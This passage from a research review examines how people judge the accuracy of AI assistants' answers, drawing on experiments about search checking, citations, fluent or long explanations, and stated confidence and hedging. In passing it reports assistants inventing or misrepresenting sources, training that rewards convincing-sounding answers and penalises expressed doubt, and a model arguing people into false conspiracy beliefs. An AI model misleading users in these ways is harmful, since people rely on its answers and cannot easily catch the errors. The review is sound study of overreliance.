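The choice of questions is another possible explanation. For the chatbot's wrong answers, the researchers picked the most common misleading answer in the search results. For example, bottlenose dolphins passed the mirror test in a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became better known, and several websites say the elephants were first. A participant who searched could easily find a page that supported the chatbot's wrong answer.

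The team recommends consulting other AI tools, but the evidence for this advice is weak. People who generally used such tools more were more accurate, but the same person was no more accurate on the questions where they used them more. This suggests that people who tend to consult other AI tools do better for some other reason, and that consulting them may add little. The link between tool use and accuracy was also clear only when the chatbot was right, and a second tool needed only to confirm its answer.

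Search results can make people worse at spotting errors. Huang and Hong asked 15 people with technical backgrounds to judge ChatGPT's answers to 30 yes-or-no questions about Alzheimer's disease, 28 of them right and two wrong. Participants judged all the answers first from their own knowledge and then again beside ten Google results. With the results, they accepted 77 percent of the right answers, up from 70 percent. But they also accepted an average of 1.47 of the two wrong answers, up from 1.00, a change that just missed statistical significance (p = .052). In the noticing model, f (the share of right answers rejected) fell from .30 to .23 and q (the share of wrong answers rejected) fell from .50 to .27, which narrowed the gap between them from .20 to .04.

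Much of the initial q reflected doubt rather than recognition that the answers were wrong, because "I'm not sure" counted as a rejection. Before the search, only three participants called the first wrong answer incorrect, and nobody called the second one incorrect. The second answer claimed that tremor is common in Alzheimer's disease. The search results mentioned tremor as a symptom of Parkinson's disease without explaining the difference, and only three participants rejected the answer after reading them. The study tested only two wrong answers. Everyone also saw the answers without search results first, so a second look may itself have made people more accepting. Participants who clicked on more links tended to accept fewer wrong answers (r = −.63).

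Clearer search results seem to help more. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 560 US participants each rate the accuracy of nine answers, of which three were correct, three had a minor error and three had a major one. One correct answer was that swallowed gum passes through the body, and the version with a minor error also included the claim that it can often cause a blockage. Some participants saw only the answers, some also saw three Google results, and some had to run a search themselves. Without search results, participants rated correct answers 0.32 points higher than those with minor errors on a five-point scale. The gap was 0.62 points when the researchers supplied the results and 0.74 when participants searched.

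The search results in this experiment included a correct answer about nine times out of ten, which probably explains much of the contrast with the Alzheimer's study. The experiment shows what checking can achieve when researchers require it or put the evidence on the screen, but not how many people would check unprompted.

### Language-model search and ordinary search

People who use an ordinary search engine usually have to read some sources to find an answer, so they do a little checking even if they don't intend to. A language model can remove that step. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 participants to make five choices, each between two SUVs for a delivery business. The better SUV had more cargo space relative to its length. Some participants used a search engine built on Bing, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5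 that wrote out an answer.

Participants with the language model took about half as long per task as those with ordinary search (1.6 minutes against 3.4) and were as accurate on the first four tasks. For the fifth, the researchers chose a car whose cargo space the model often got wrong because it confused the figures for seats up and seats down. On this task, 93 percent of participants with ordinary search chose correctly, compared with 47 percent of those with the language model.

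All 51 participants in the language-model group chose the vehicle that the tool's information favoured. For 27 of them, this information was wrong, and none of the 27 tried another query. Afterwards, the two groups rated their tools almost equally reliable, and the language-model group enjoyed the experience much more. Newer models may not make this mistake, but the experiment is about what people do when a model does make one.

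Checking an assistant's answers less does not necessarily do harm when the assistant is usually right. NIM's *How Generative AI Is Transforming Consumer Decision Making* describes a study in which 1,503 US participants chose a smartphone or theme park, using either ChatGPT or Google as their main tool. They could also visit any other website. According to Yazan and colleagues, the ChatGPT users visited fewer websites and performed no worse.

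In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether a visible warning would make people check. All 120 participants used a language model. For two of the three groups, the tool highlighted in red any measurement that the model had given a probability of 50 percent or less. One of these groups also saw the other measurements in green. On the difficult task, 26 percent chose correctly without highlighting, 53 percent with red alone and 58 percent with both colours.

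The improvement came largely from second queries. Among participants in the highlighted groups who began by asking for a full comparison, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question on an easy task and 15 of 31 did so on the difficult one. Without highlighting, only 2 of 19 did so on either task. People can therefore check selectively if an on-screen cue shows them where to look. However, the set-up was favourable because the warnings tended to mark figures that were incorrect, and the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every query after the first. Users of ordinary assistants who ask again may receive the same error.

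### Citations that people open and citations they only see

A citation lets the user check an answer, but it can also make the answer look well supported to someone who never opens it. Warren and colleagues point out that assistants sometimes misrepresent or invent their sources, so the presence of a citation is a poor sign that an answer is well supported.

Most people don't open citations. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) reports a Pew Research finding that Google users clicked on a source inside an AI summary in only 1 percent of visits. Participants in a study by Yazan and colleagues checked much more often, but they preferred to run their own searches, and links from the chatbot made up only about 1 percent of the ordinary web pages they visited.

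People click on references more often when researchers ask them to judge answers, but still not often. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. The students clicked on references most often with ChatGPT, at a rate of about 12 percent. Their average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for some assistants with less accurate references.

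In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of sources and explanations. In their main experiment, 308 participants answered eight difficult two-choice factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. Each of its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. Participants never learned whether an answer was right. The table shows how often they gave the same answer as Theta.

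| What accompanied Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The first difference is negative because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible. Explanations made participants more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources worked better as a check, because they made participants more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones.

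Some of this benefit probably came from opening the sources. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37 percent of the time if they clicked on a source, 24 percent if they saw sources but didn't click, and about 20 percent if there were none. The participants who clicked may have been more careful in other ways. Even so, they gave the wrong answer in 63 percent of these cases, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

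In the same experiment, citations worked as a sign of quality even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, including sources raised participants' average confidence in their own answers from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale and reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65 to 47 percent. In written comments, 29 participants said they had gone against Theta when it gave no sources.

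Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested this second role more directly by using citations that had nothing to do with the answer. They asked 303 participants to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each reply. The replies had zero, one or five citations, and for some participants the links were taken at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Even random citations increased trust, though less than valid ones did.

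Users can also check an answer by looking for contradictions within it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside population figures of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants followed 70 percent of the self-contradictory wrong answers and 83 percent of the consistent ones. The contradictions arose naturally in only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

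### Changes in trust after checking

Ding and colleagues link checking to the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is partly to stop monitoring them. Participants checked fewer than 10 percent of the answers that had citations, even though they only had to move the mouse over the citation number to see the web address. They reported less trust in the answers they checked. They may have checked answers they already doubted, or the addresses may have given them reason for doubt.

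The clicks recorded by Kim and colleagues help separate these explanations. Participants opened sources about equally often for right and wrong answers, so any doubts they had beforehand did not reflect whether Theta was right. But when Theta was wrong, those who clicked rated its justification 0.79 points lower than those who did not, compared with a difference of 0.25 points when it was right. The extra difference for wrong answers probably reflects what people read in the sources.

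Nahar and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see search results or not, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. At the end, participants rated the language model on competence, reliability, likability, helpfulness and their willingness to use it. The average rating was 3.55 out of 5 without search results, 3.34 with results on the screen and 3.33 after participants ran their own searches, a small effect (d of about .23). Two-thirds of the answers contained errors, so the lower ratings were justified and arguably still too high.

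### How far checking can replace feedback

Participants in the older detection tasks could often see without extra effort whether the machine was right, whatever they thought of it. Checking an assistant's answer takes effort, and people who already trust the assistant seem to check least. Those who do check may also find ambiguous evidence.

If users check 10 percent of answers and a check exposes seven errors in ten, checking reveals 7 percent of errors. Yazan and colleagues observed a checking rate of about 60 percent, which would reveal about 42 percent of errors. People probably check less in everyday use, because the study's participants had a search button beside every answer and knew that the researchers were recording their visits. The 60 percent rate also averages people who always checked with people who never did. The older relation between performance and trust could therefore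 hold fairly well for habitual checkers, at least on questions that a search can settle, and hardly at all for everyone else.

These experiments do not test that prediction directly, because none of them compared trust in a more accurate assistant with trust in a less accurate one. Theta was right half the time for everyone, as was the chatbot in the mirror-test experiment. The results show that checking sometimes helps people judge a particular answer, but they do not show that it brings people's trust in an assistant into line with its accuracy. A direct test could repeat the feedback experiment by Jones and colleagues, but give participants a search button instead of showing them the correct answer.

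## Fluent, detailed and long answers

Someone who does not check an answer can still judge it by its wording. Three tidy paragraphs about a clause in a lease suggest that the writer knows about leases. That is often true of a human adviser, but a language model can write equally tidy paragraphs about a clause it has misread.

### Processing fluency

Processing fluency is the ease with which people take in information. It may come from a familiar idea, simple wording or clear print, and people tend to treat it as evidence about the claim itself. Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed participants statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. Participants were more likely to judge the easily read statements true. The essay *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth* applies this finding to language models. It calls such a model "a fluency machine"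 and suggests that the model's reputation for intelligence adds to the effect.

Ease of reading also affects what people think of the writer. Oppenheimer found that readers judged authors less intelligent when a text used needlessly complicated words or a hard-to-read font (*Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, 2006). But when the difficulty had an obvious and irrelevant cause, readers overcorrected and judged the author more favorably.

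If people can discount difficulty when they know its cause, they might also discount a chatbot's fluency once they know it writes fluently about everything. Experiments with language models offer some evidence on whether they do.

### Polish as a signal of competence

Polish in human writing has some value as evidence because clear paragraphs take time and are much harder to write for someone who does not understand the subject. A language model learns from an enormous quantity of text, so it can produce good prose just as easily on topics where its facts are wrong. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge.

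Bayes' rule shows how much the change in cost matters. The odds that a polished answer is right are

odds before reading × P(polished | right) / P(polished | wrong)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human adviser is right 75 percent of the time, and that 60 percent of the right answers are polished but only 20 percent of the wrong ones. Polish is three times as common among the right answers, so it raises the odds that an answer is right from 3:1 to 9:1, or from a 75 to a 90 percent chance. Now suppose that a language model is also right 75 percent of the time, but that 99 percent of its right answers and 98 percent of its wrong ones are polished. Polish is only about 1.01 times as common among the right answers, so a polished answer still has about a 75 percent chance of being right.

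A reader who judges the model by the standard that worked for the human adviser will believe nearly every answer is 90 percent likely to be right, which is too high, and will be unable to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Lowering the reader's expectations would correct the overestimate but would not help them identify which answers are wrong.

### What the model knows and what users believe

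Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured both mistakes. They compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the probability that the model internally assigns to its answer being correct, which users of an ordinary assistant do not see.

In the first experiment, 122 US participants each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Some saw multiple-choice exam questions with explanations from GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions with explanations from GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions on which the model's confidence ranged from nearly certain to close to guessing.

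The team measured how well people separated right answers from wrong ones by calculating the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer would receive a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives .50 and perfect judgement gives 1. The models' internal confidence scored between .75 and .78, while participants scored about .59 or .60. The models' internal confidence therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it. If the ratings roughly follow a normal distribution, these scores correspond to a d of between .3 and .4 for participants and about 1 for the models.

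This is somewhat better than the .084 that Warren and colleagues got with a single chatbot screenshot. Participants in the newer experiment were explicitly asked to judge each answer, which may have made them read more critically. Believing they knew the subject didn't help them much. With GPT-3.5, participants who rated their expertise in a topic above 50 percent scored .600 and the rest scored .579, a difference too small to count as evidence.

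Participants also overestimated how often the models were right. This result is harder to interpret because the models answered only 50 to 63 percent of the selected questions correctly. Someone with a reasonable idea of how well a chatbot does on everyday questions would have looked overconfident on this harder set. But the choice of questions does not explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since including many doubtful answers gave them more differences to detect.

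Steyvers and colleagues offer two hypotheses about why explanations sound better than the model's own confidence warrants. The first concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers adjust a model towards the answers people prefer. People tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations, so this training may teach the model to write convincingly whether or not it has good grounds. The second is that a model writes its explanation after settling on an answer. The words most likely to follow an answer are words that support it, so the explanation supports the answer even when the model nearly chose another. The experiments do not test either hypothesis, and both could be true.

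### Longer explanations

In a second experiment, with 179 participants, the researchers varied the length of the explanation. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version, about nine words long, contained only the answer and a phrase expressing a degree of certainty. The researchers varied that phrase as well, and it also affected participants' confidence.

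The model first chose its answer, and the researchers then asked it to explain that answer at a given length. Some participants saw long explanations and others saw short ones for the same answers, so length could not indicate whether an answer was right.

Participants were nevertheless more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with none. The long explanations did not appear to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored .54 on that measure with long explanations and .57 with none, and the statistical test favoured no difference. A longer explanation contains more reasons, and good reasons ought to raise confidence, but if participants had been weighing the reasons, they should also have become better at telling which answers were right.

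One of the short explanations gave a false reason for a correct answer. The question was about two carts that collide and stick together, and the model answered that they then have the same velocity. Its reason was that velocity "is conserved in collisions", which is false (momentum is conserved). A reader who knew enough physics to notice the mistake might have rejected the correct answer because of it.

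Most participants did not have that kind of knowledge. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, slightly less often than the model, which was right on 39 percent of those questions.

The evidence that length raises confidence is strong, but the size of the effect is less clear. Steyvers and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 25 for long against short explanations, which means the data are 25 times as likely if length makes a difference as if it makes none. A small effect can produce a large Bayes factor when the measurements are consistent.

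The effect may also depend on how much the reader cares. Steyvers and colleagues relate their result to earlier research on persuasion, including a 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo. Students with little stake in a proposal were more persuaded when they read more arguments for it, even weak ones, while students whom it would affect responded to the quality of the arguments. Participants in the explanation experiments received a fixed payment and had no use for the answers. Someone who needed the answer, such as a tenant about to sign a lease, would probably read more closely.

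Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, build a general account on a similar contrast. They argue that fluent text encourages quick, intuitive acceptance, and that users should respond with slow, deliberate reasoning. Their paper is conceptual, and its main case is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that the company's LaMDA model was sentient because of its emotional and articulate replies. One such case can illustrate the account but gives little evidence of how ordinary users judge factual answers.

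An experiment with 419 participants, reported in *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), gives the account some support. A warning that language models can produce false content lowered the perceived accuracy of passages with minor and major errors but had no significant effect on genuine ones. Participants seem to have used information in the text that they would otherwise have missed, since suspicion alone should have lowered their ratings of every passage. Closer reading can therefore weaken the influence of polished writing, at least where readers know enough to recognize an error. It could not have helped much for the participants who overruled GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, because they had too little knowledge of their own to reason from.

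Extra detail also gives an answer more chances to be wrong, which readers may not consider. If each claim has a 97 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, an answer with three claims is entirely correct with probability .97³, or about 91 percent. With twelve claims, the probability falls to .97¹², or about 69 percent. The main point may be just as sound in the longer answer, and some of the errors will be trivial. But it is a mistake to grow more confident that everything in an answer is true as the answer gets longer.

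### Medical and programming answers

Medical advice is a more serious test, because patients often act on it without being able to judge it. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 real questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a site where physicians answer medical questions. They had GPT-3 answer the same questions, and four physicians rated each of its answers as accurate, possibly accurate or inaccurate. By these ratings, 56 percent of GPT-3's answers had high accuracy and 44 percent low accuracy.

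In the main experiment, 96 people without medical training each saw ten questions, each with an answer from either a doctor or GPT-3, without knowing which had written it. The table gives the results, with ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Source of the answer | Called it valid | Trustworthiness | Ease of understanding | Would follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.58 | 4.00 |
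| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 4.48 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.97 | 3.68 |

Participants trusted the high-accuracy GPT-3 answers slightly more than the low-accuracy ones, by 0.20 points, a small effect (d of about .21). They rejected 13 percent of the low-accuracy answers and 5 percent of the high-accuracy ones, so in the model of noticing, q exceeded f by only 8 points. They trusted the low-accuracy answers about as much as the doctors' replies, and the differences in willingness to follow the advice were not statistically significant.

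The table also shows that people found GPT-3's answers easier to understand than the doctors'. The answers did not differ significantly in word count or on a standard readability formula, so the difference may lie in how they were put together. One doctor's reply to a football player who wanted to tape his fingers contained several typing errors and an unclosed bracket, while GPT-3 answered in complete, orderly sentences. When another patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin, the doctor said no and then explained the usual treatment in technical terms. GPT-3 replied in one smooth sentence that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to.

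Ease of understanding may therefore explain some of the trust in GPT-3's answers, but the experiment cannot establish this because it did not vary ease while keeping the content the same. The doctors' replies also differed from GPT-3's in many ways besides style. A direct test would present right and wrong answers, each in a fluent and a clumsy version.

The label "low accuracy" also covers some answers that were doubtful or incomplete rather than wrong, because an answer could receive it if three of the four physicians called it possibly accurate and the fourth called it accurate. The word "over-trust" in the paper's title is not entirely fair to the participants either. Six other physicians, who rated the answers without knowing the sources, found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3's answers as a whole and the doctors'. Three physicians who knew the sources rated GPT-3's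 answers lower, which the team attributes to bias, although the two groups were different people. If the blind ratings are right, it was reasonable on average for participants to trust GPT-3 about as much as the doctors, but their mistake was to trust its good and bad answers almost equally.

Programmers should be harder to mislead, since they can often recognize a mistake in code. Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024) reports that a Purdue University study found misinformation in 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions, and that people were more likely to trust the answers because ChatGPT was polite and well-spoken. The Purdue paper, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* by Kabir and colleagues, supports a weaker conclusion. Its participants preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 35 percent of the time, often because the answers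 were thorough and well written, and they overlooked the misinformation 39 percent of the time. Style evidently had some influence on people with relevant knowledge, but in most comparisons it did not lead them to prefer ChatGPT's answer.

### Trust after a false argument

In all these experiments, people trusted wrong answers nearly as much as right ones. In a series of experiments by Costello and colleagues (2026), a language model gained more trust by arguing for something false. The model argued either for or against a conspiracy theory, and participants whom it argued into a theory reported more trust in AI than those it argued out of one.

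The model raised belief in conspiracy theories much less when the researchers instructed it to use only accurate information. A later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the beliefs the model had produced.

Fluency alone is unlikely to explain the difference in trust, because the model could write equally well for or against a conspiracy. People may find an argument for a conspiracy more interesting, or they may prefer an assistant that raises a possibility to one that rules it out. Whatever the reason, participants who accepted the false argument missed its errors and also came to trust the assistant more. As far as they could tell, they had learned something from a capable assistant, so their trust rose for much the same reason it would after a good answer.

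### When fluency is a fair guide

It can be reasonable to trust fluent answers. Early chatbots often wrote clumsily and were often wrong, and later models improved in both respects. Better writing may well go with greater accuracy across models, so a user who prefers the more articulate assistant may be choosing the more reliable one.

A simple calculation shows how strong this argument is. Suppose an old assistant writes fluently 60 percent of the time and is right 50 percent of the time, while a new one writes fluently 99 percent of the time and is right 90 percent of the time. For each assistant, fluent and clumsy answers are equally likely to be right. If an answer is equally likely to come from either assistant, its chance of being right is 70 percent before anyone reads it. That chance rises to about 75 percent if the answer is fluent, because it is then more likely to have come from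 the new assistant, and falls to about 51 percent if it is clumsy.

Clumsy writing is thus more informative than good writing, which adds little information, and none for users who know which assistant they are using, as nearly everyone does. They have already chosen an assistant and need to know whether a particular answer is right. The medical experiment found no reliable difference in length or readability between GPT-3's better and worse answers, as one would expect if style is no guide to the quality of a single model's answers. Fluency also becomes less helpful for choosing between models as the remaining clumsy systems fall out of use.

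Length could be a better guide to accuracy when a model works through a problem before answering, because the extra steps can improve the answer and give a reader who can follow them something to check. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the model wrote its long explanations after choosing its answer, so they could not improve it. The finding that length misleads people therefore applies most clearly to justifications written after the answer. It also comes from models that are now several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so a reader who trusts a polished answer will be wrong less often, but this does not make the reader better at recognizing wrong answers.

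### Performance against attributes

These experiments weaken the older claim that performance matters more for trust than a machine's other attributes, but they do not reverse it. In the medical study, the gap in trustworthiness between GPT-3's accurate and inaccurate answers (0.20 points) was about the same as the gap between its inaccurate answers and the doctors' replies (0.21 points). Whatever made people prefer GPT-3's way of answering was therefore associated with about as large a difference in trust as accuracy was. In the explanation experiments, accuracy had a small effect on confidence and length had a definite one, but without comparable effect sizes we cannot tell which was larger. These experiments also measured trust in single answers, whereas the robot studies mostly measured trust in a machine after people had worked with it.

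The results help to interpret Yu's finding that people tend to trust an AI more when its information is rich, precise and personal. Steyvers and colleagues made answers more detailed without making them more accurate, and people's confidence in them still rose. For language models, this relation is probably at least partly due to how an answer looks, so it should not count as evidence that people respond to accuracy.

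## Confidence and doubt expressed by the assistant

An assistant may open an answer about a lease clause with "I'm certain that" or "I'm not sure, but", or it may not mention how reliable the answer is. Unlike an answer's length or polish, these phrases are explicitly about whether it is right. They could partly make up for missing feedback if assistants expressed doubt mainly about wrong answers and users took that doubt seriously.

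### Three kinds of confidence

A model's internal confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues measured it by taking the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D and rescaling them to add up to one. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true".

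Stated confidence is what the model puts into words, and inferred confidence is the probability a user gives the answer after reading it. Both can differ widely from each other and from the model's internal probability. For example, a model might give an answer an internal probability of .55 and still write "I'm sure", which could lead the user to infer a probability of .95.

The assistant's internal confidence was somewhat too high on the multiple-choice questions and too low on the trivia questions. The assistant's wording may not match its internal confidence, and readers may interpret the same phrase differently.

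### Calibration error

Calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose readers take "I'm certain" to mean a 95 percent chance of being right, but answers with this wording are right 70 percent of the time. The calibration error for those answers is .25.

To summarize a whole set of answers, researchers group them by level of confidence and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the expected calibration error:

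ECE = Σ (n / N) × |confidence − accuracy|

Here n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. If 60 of 100 answers begin with "I'm certain", they contribute .6 × .25, or .15. The other 40 begin with "I think", which readers take to mean a 60 percent chance of being right. If 55 percent of those answers are right, they contribute .4 × .05, or .02. The expected calibration error is the sum of the two, .17.

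A low calibration error does not guarantee that stated confidence is useful. An assistant that is right 70 percent of the time could reduce its calibration error to zero by attaching "70 percent sure" to every answer. Users would trust it the right amount on average, but the label would not help them decide which answers to reject. Stated confidence is a performance cue only to the extent that it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and is otherwise a surface cue.

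### How closely wording followed accuracy

By this standard, confident phrases from early language models were a weak cue to performance. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked nine models from the GPT, Claude and Llama 2 families 284 multiple-choice exam questions. When the prompt contained only the question, about 5 percent of answers expressed confidence or doubt. When the researchers asked for such expressions, the models produced more confident phrases than doubtful ones.

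Confidently worded answers were right 53 percent of the time and doubtfully worded ones 32 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The odds of being right were about 2.4 times as high for the confident answers. The wording is therefore useful information, but anyone who took "I'm certain" literally would have been wrong nearly half the time.

The researchers collected these answers in 2023, so the figures are out of date, but their explanation of why the models rarely expressed doubt may still hold. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model scores the possible answers. One publicly available reward model penalized doubt heavily, giving plain answers an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. The human ratings behind that model showed only a small bias against doubt, with doubtful phrases appearing in 4.5 percent of the texts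 that people preferred and 5.0 percent of those they rejected.

Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of matching the wording more closely to the model's internal confidence. Participants had seen answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's internal confidence. The researchers kept only the ratings where the phrase happened to match that confidence. In this subset, participants' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

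This was a simulation from existing data, so it does not show how people would react to an assistant whose wording consistently matched its confidence. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions also did not become more accurate, probably because few of them knew enough to improve on the model's answers. An honest "I'm not sure" helps most when the user can look up the answer or ask someone else.

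### How people read plain and doubtful statements

Zhou and colleagues also tested how people interpret the phrases by having 25 participants play a trivia game with a fictional AI agent called Marvin. For each question about a little-known capital city, participants saw only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later.

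Participants relied on Marvin nearly 90 percent of the time after a confident opening and about 10 percent after a doubtful one. Surprisingly, plain openings such as "The answer is" also led to reliance nearly 90 percent of the time, apparently because participants took the absence of doubt as a sign of confidence. This matters because most of the models' answers were plain statements, including many of the wrong ones.

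The contrast is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use, since participants saw only the opening words. But stated confidence still mattered when Steyvers and colleagues showed participants the answer and often a full explanation. They were clearly more confident after "somewhat sure" than after "not sure", and even more confident after "sure".

The effect of a phrase can also depend on how confident an assistant usually sounds. In *Rel-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had 50 participants answer geography questions with two agents. One mixed confident phrases with moderate ones such as "I'm pretty sure it's", and the other mixed the same moderate phrases with doubtful ones. Participants relied on the moderate phrases about five percentage points more often when they came from the agent that usually sounded doubtful. They seem to have taken "I'm pretty sure" as encouragement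 from that agent but as a warning from the more confident one.

The subject of the question also mattered. In another of the team's experiments, participants relied on moderately confident openings 59 percent of the time for college mathematics and 50 percent for law, perhaps because they expected a computer to be good at calculation. Developers therefore cannot assume that people will understand a phrase the same way in every context, even if it has the right meaning on average.

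Confident wording also affected participants' opinion of the agents. They rated the usually confident agent 3.35 out of 5 for competence and the usually doubtful one 2.45, and 74 percent were willing to work with the confident agent again, compared with 40 percent for the doubtful one. Participants never saw either agent's complete answers, so their belief in the agents' ability, which in Yu's analysis correlated strongly with trust, must have come largely from the agents' wording.

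Two studies from 2025 suggest that the confidence an assistant expresses affects how people judge answers. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment, completed by 1,364 people, in which seeing a model's answers raised participants' confidence in their own. The increase was particularly large when they also saw the model's stated confidence. Witten (2025), in *AAU Research*, describes a master's thesis in which 24 participants received answers in different styles from a chatbot built on ChatGPT. They generally found confident answers more credible, but some distrusted a chatbot that sounded too sure of itself. The sample is too small to show reliably how common each reaction is.

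### Doubtful phrases placed at random

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether people respond to the wording of doubt even when it carries no information about the answer. They asked 404 US participants eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people could not answer from memory. Some participants had no AI, while the rest saw answers from a fictional search engine that was right half the time. Everyone could use other sources.

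For one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A control group saw no hedges. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges were unrelated to whether an answer was correct.

| What participants saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
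|---|---|---|
| Control group, no hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% |

In both groups that saw hedges, a hedge reduced agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones. The hedges could not have indicated which answers were wrong, so the difference must have come from participants' own knowledge or from checking. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34 percent of the hedged answers and 23 percent of the others, so even an uninformative hedge can lead people to find information elsewhere.

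Of the 186 participants who saw the hedges, 102 thought the system had been unable to answer that particular question properly, for example because its sources conflicted. These 102 treated a surface cue as a performance cue, as one would expect of people who take wording at face value.

First-person hedges seemed more effective overall than impersonal ones. Participants who saw them answered 72.8 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 67.9 percent in the impersonal group and 63.9 percent in the control group. They also agreed with the AI significantly less than the control group did and were significantly less confident in its answers. The impersonal group showed no significant drop on either measure. This may be because people take "I'm not sure" as a sign of a weakness in the system and "it's not clear" as a sign of a difficult question. About 21 percent of the first-person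 group attributed the doubt to the system's limits, compared with 7 percent of the impersonal group.

But the evidence for a difference between the two kinds of wording is weak. Agreement did not differ significantly between the two groups, and the impersonal hedge reduced agreement by more when hedged answers were compared with unhedged answers within each group. Participants in the first-person group also did better than the control group on answers without a hedge, whether those answers were right or wrong. Seeing some hedges may have made them more careful, or the group may have included more careful people.

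Participants who saw the hedges were still less accurate than those without AI, who answered 74.2 percent of the questions correctly. Nearly all of the participants without AI searched the internet themselves. Hedging removed much of the harm from a very unreliable assistant, but people with access to it still accepted about half of the wrong answers that carried a warning.

### The cost of doubt about correct answers

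An obvious objection to hedging is that it also makes people reject correct answers. The figures from the medical experiment allow a rough estimate of when the benefit exceeds this cost. Let p be the share of answers that are right, a the fall in agreement with right answers when they carry a hedge, and b the fall for wrong answers. On yes-or-no questions, hedging changes the share that users get right by

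(1 − p)b − pa

so it helps only when p is below b / (a + b).

First-person hedges lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. Hedging at random therefore helps only if the AI is right less than about 74 percent of the time. For impersonal hedges, the loss was 11.7 points and the gain 15.2, which puts the threshold at about 57 percent. Random hedging helped in the experiment because the AI was right only half the time. If the AI had been right 90 percent of the time and people had reacted in the same way, random first-person hedges would have lowered their accuracy by about 2 points and impersonal ones by about 9.

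These estimates are rough because they rest on eight questions and an exploratory analysis. They also assume that rejecting a right answer does as much harm as accepting a wrong one. If following wrong advice does five times as much harm, as it easily could in medicine, the threshold for first-person hedges rises to about 93 percent. The objection still holds for an accurate assistant that hedges everything, but it is much weaker for one that hedges mainly where it is likely to be wrong, because p is then low among the hedged answers.

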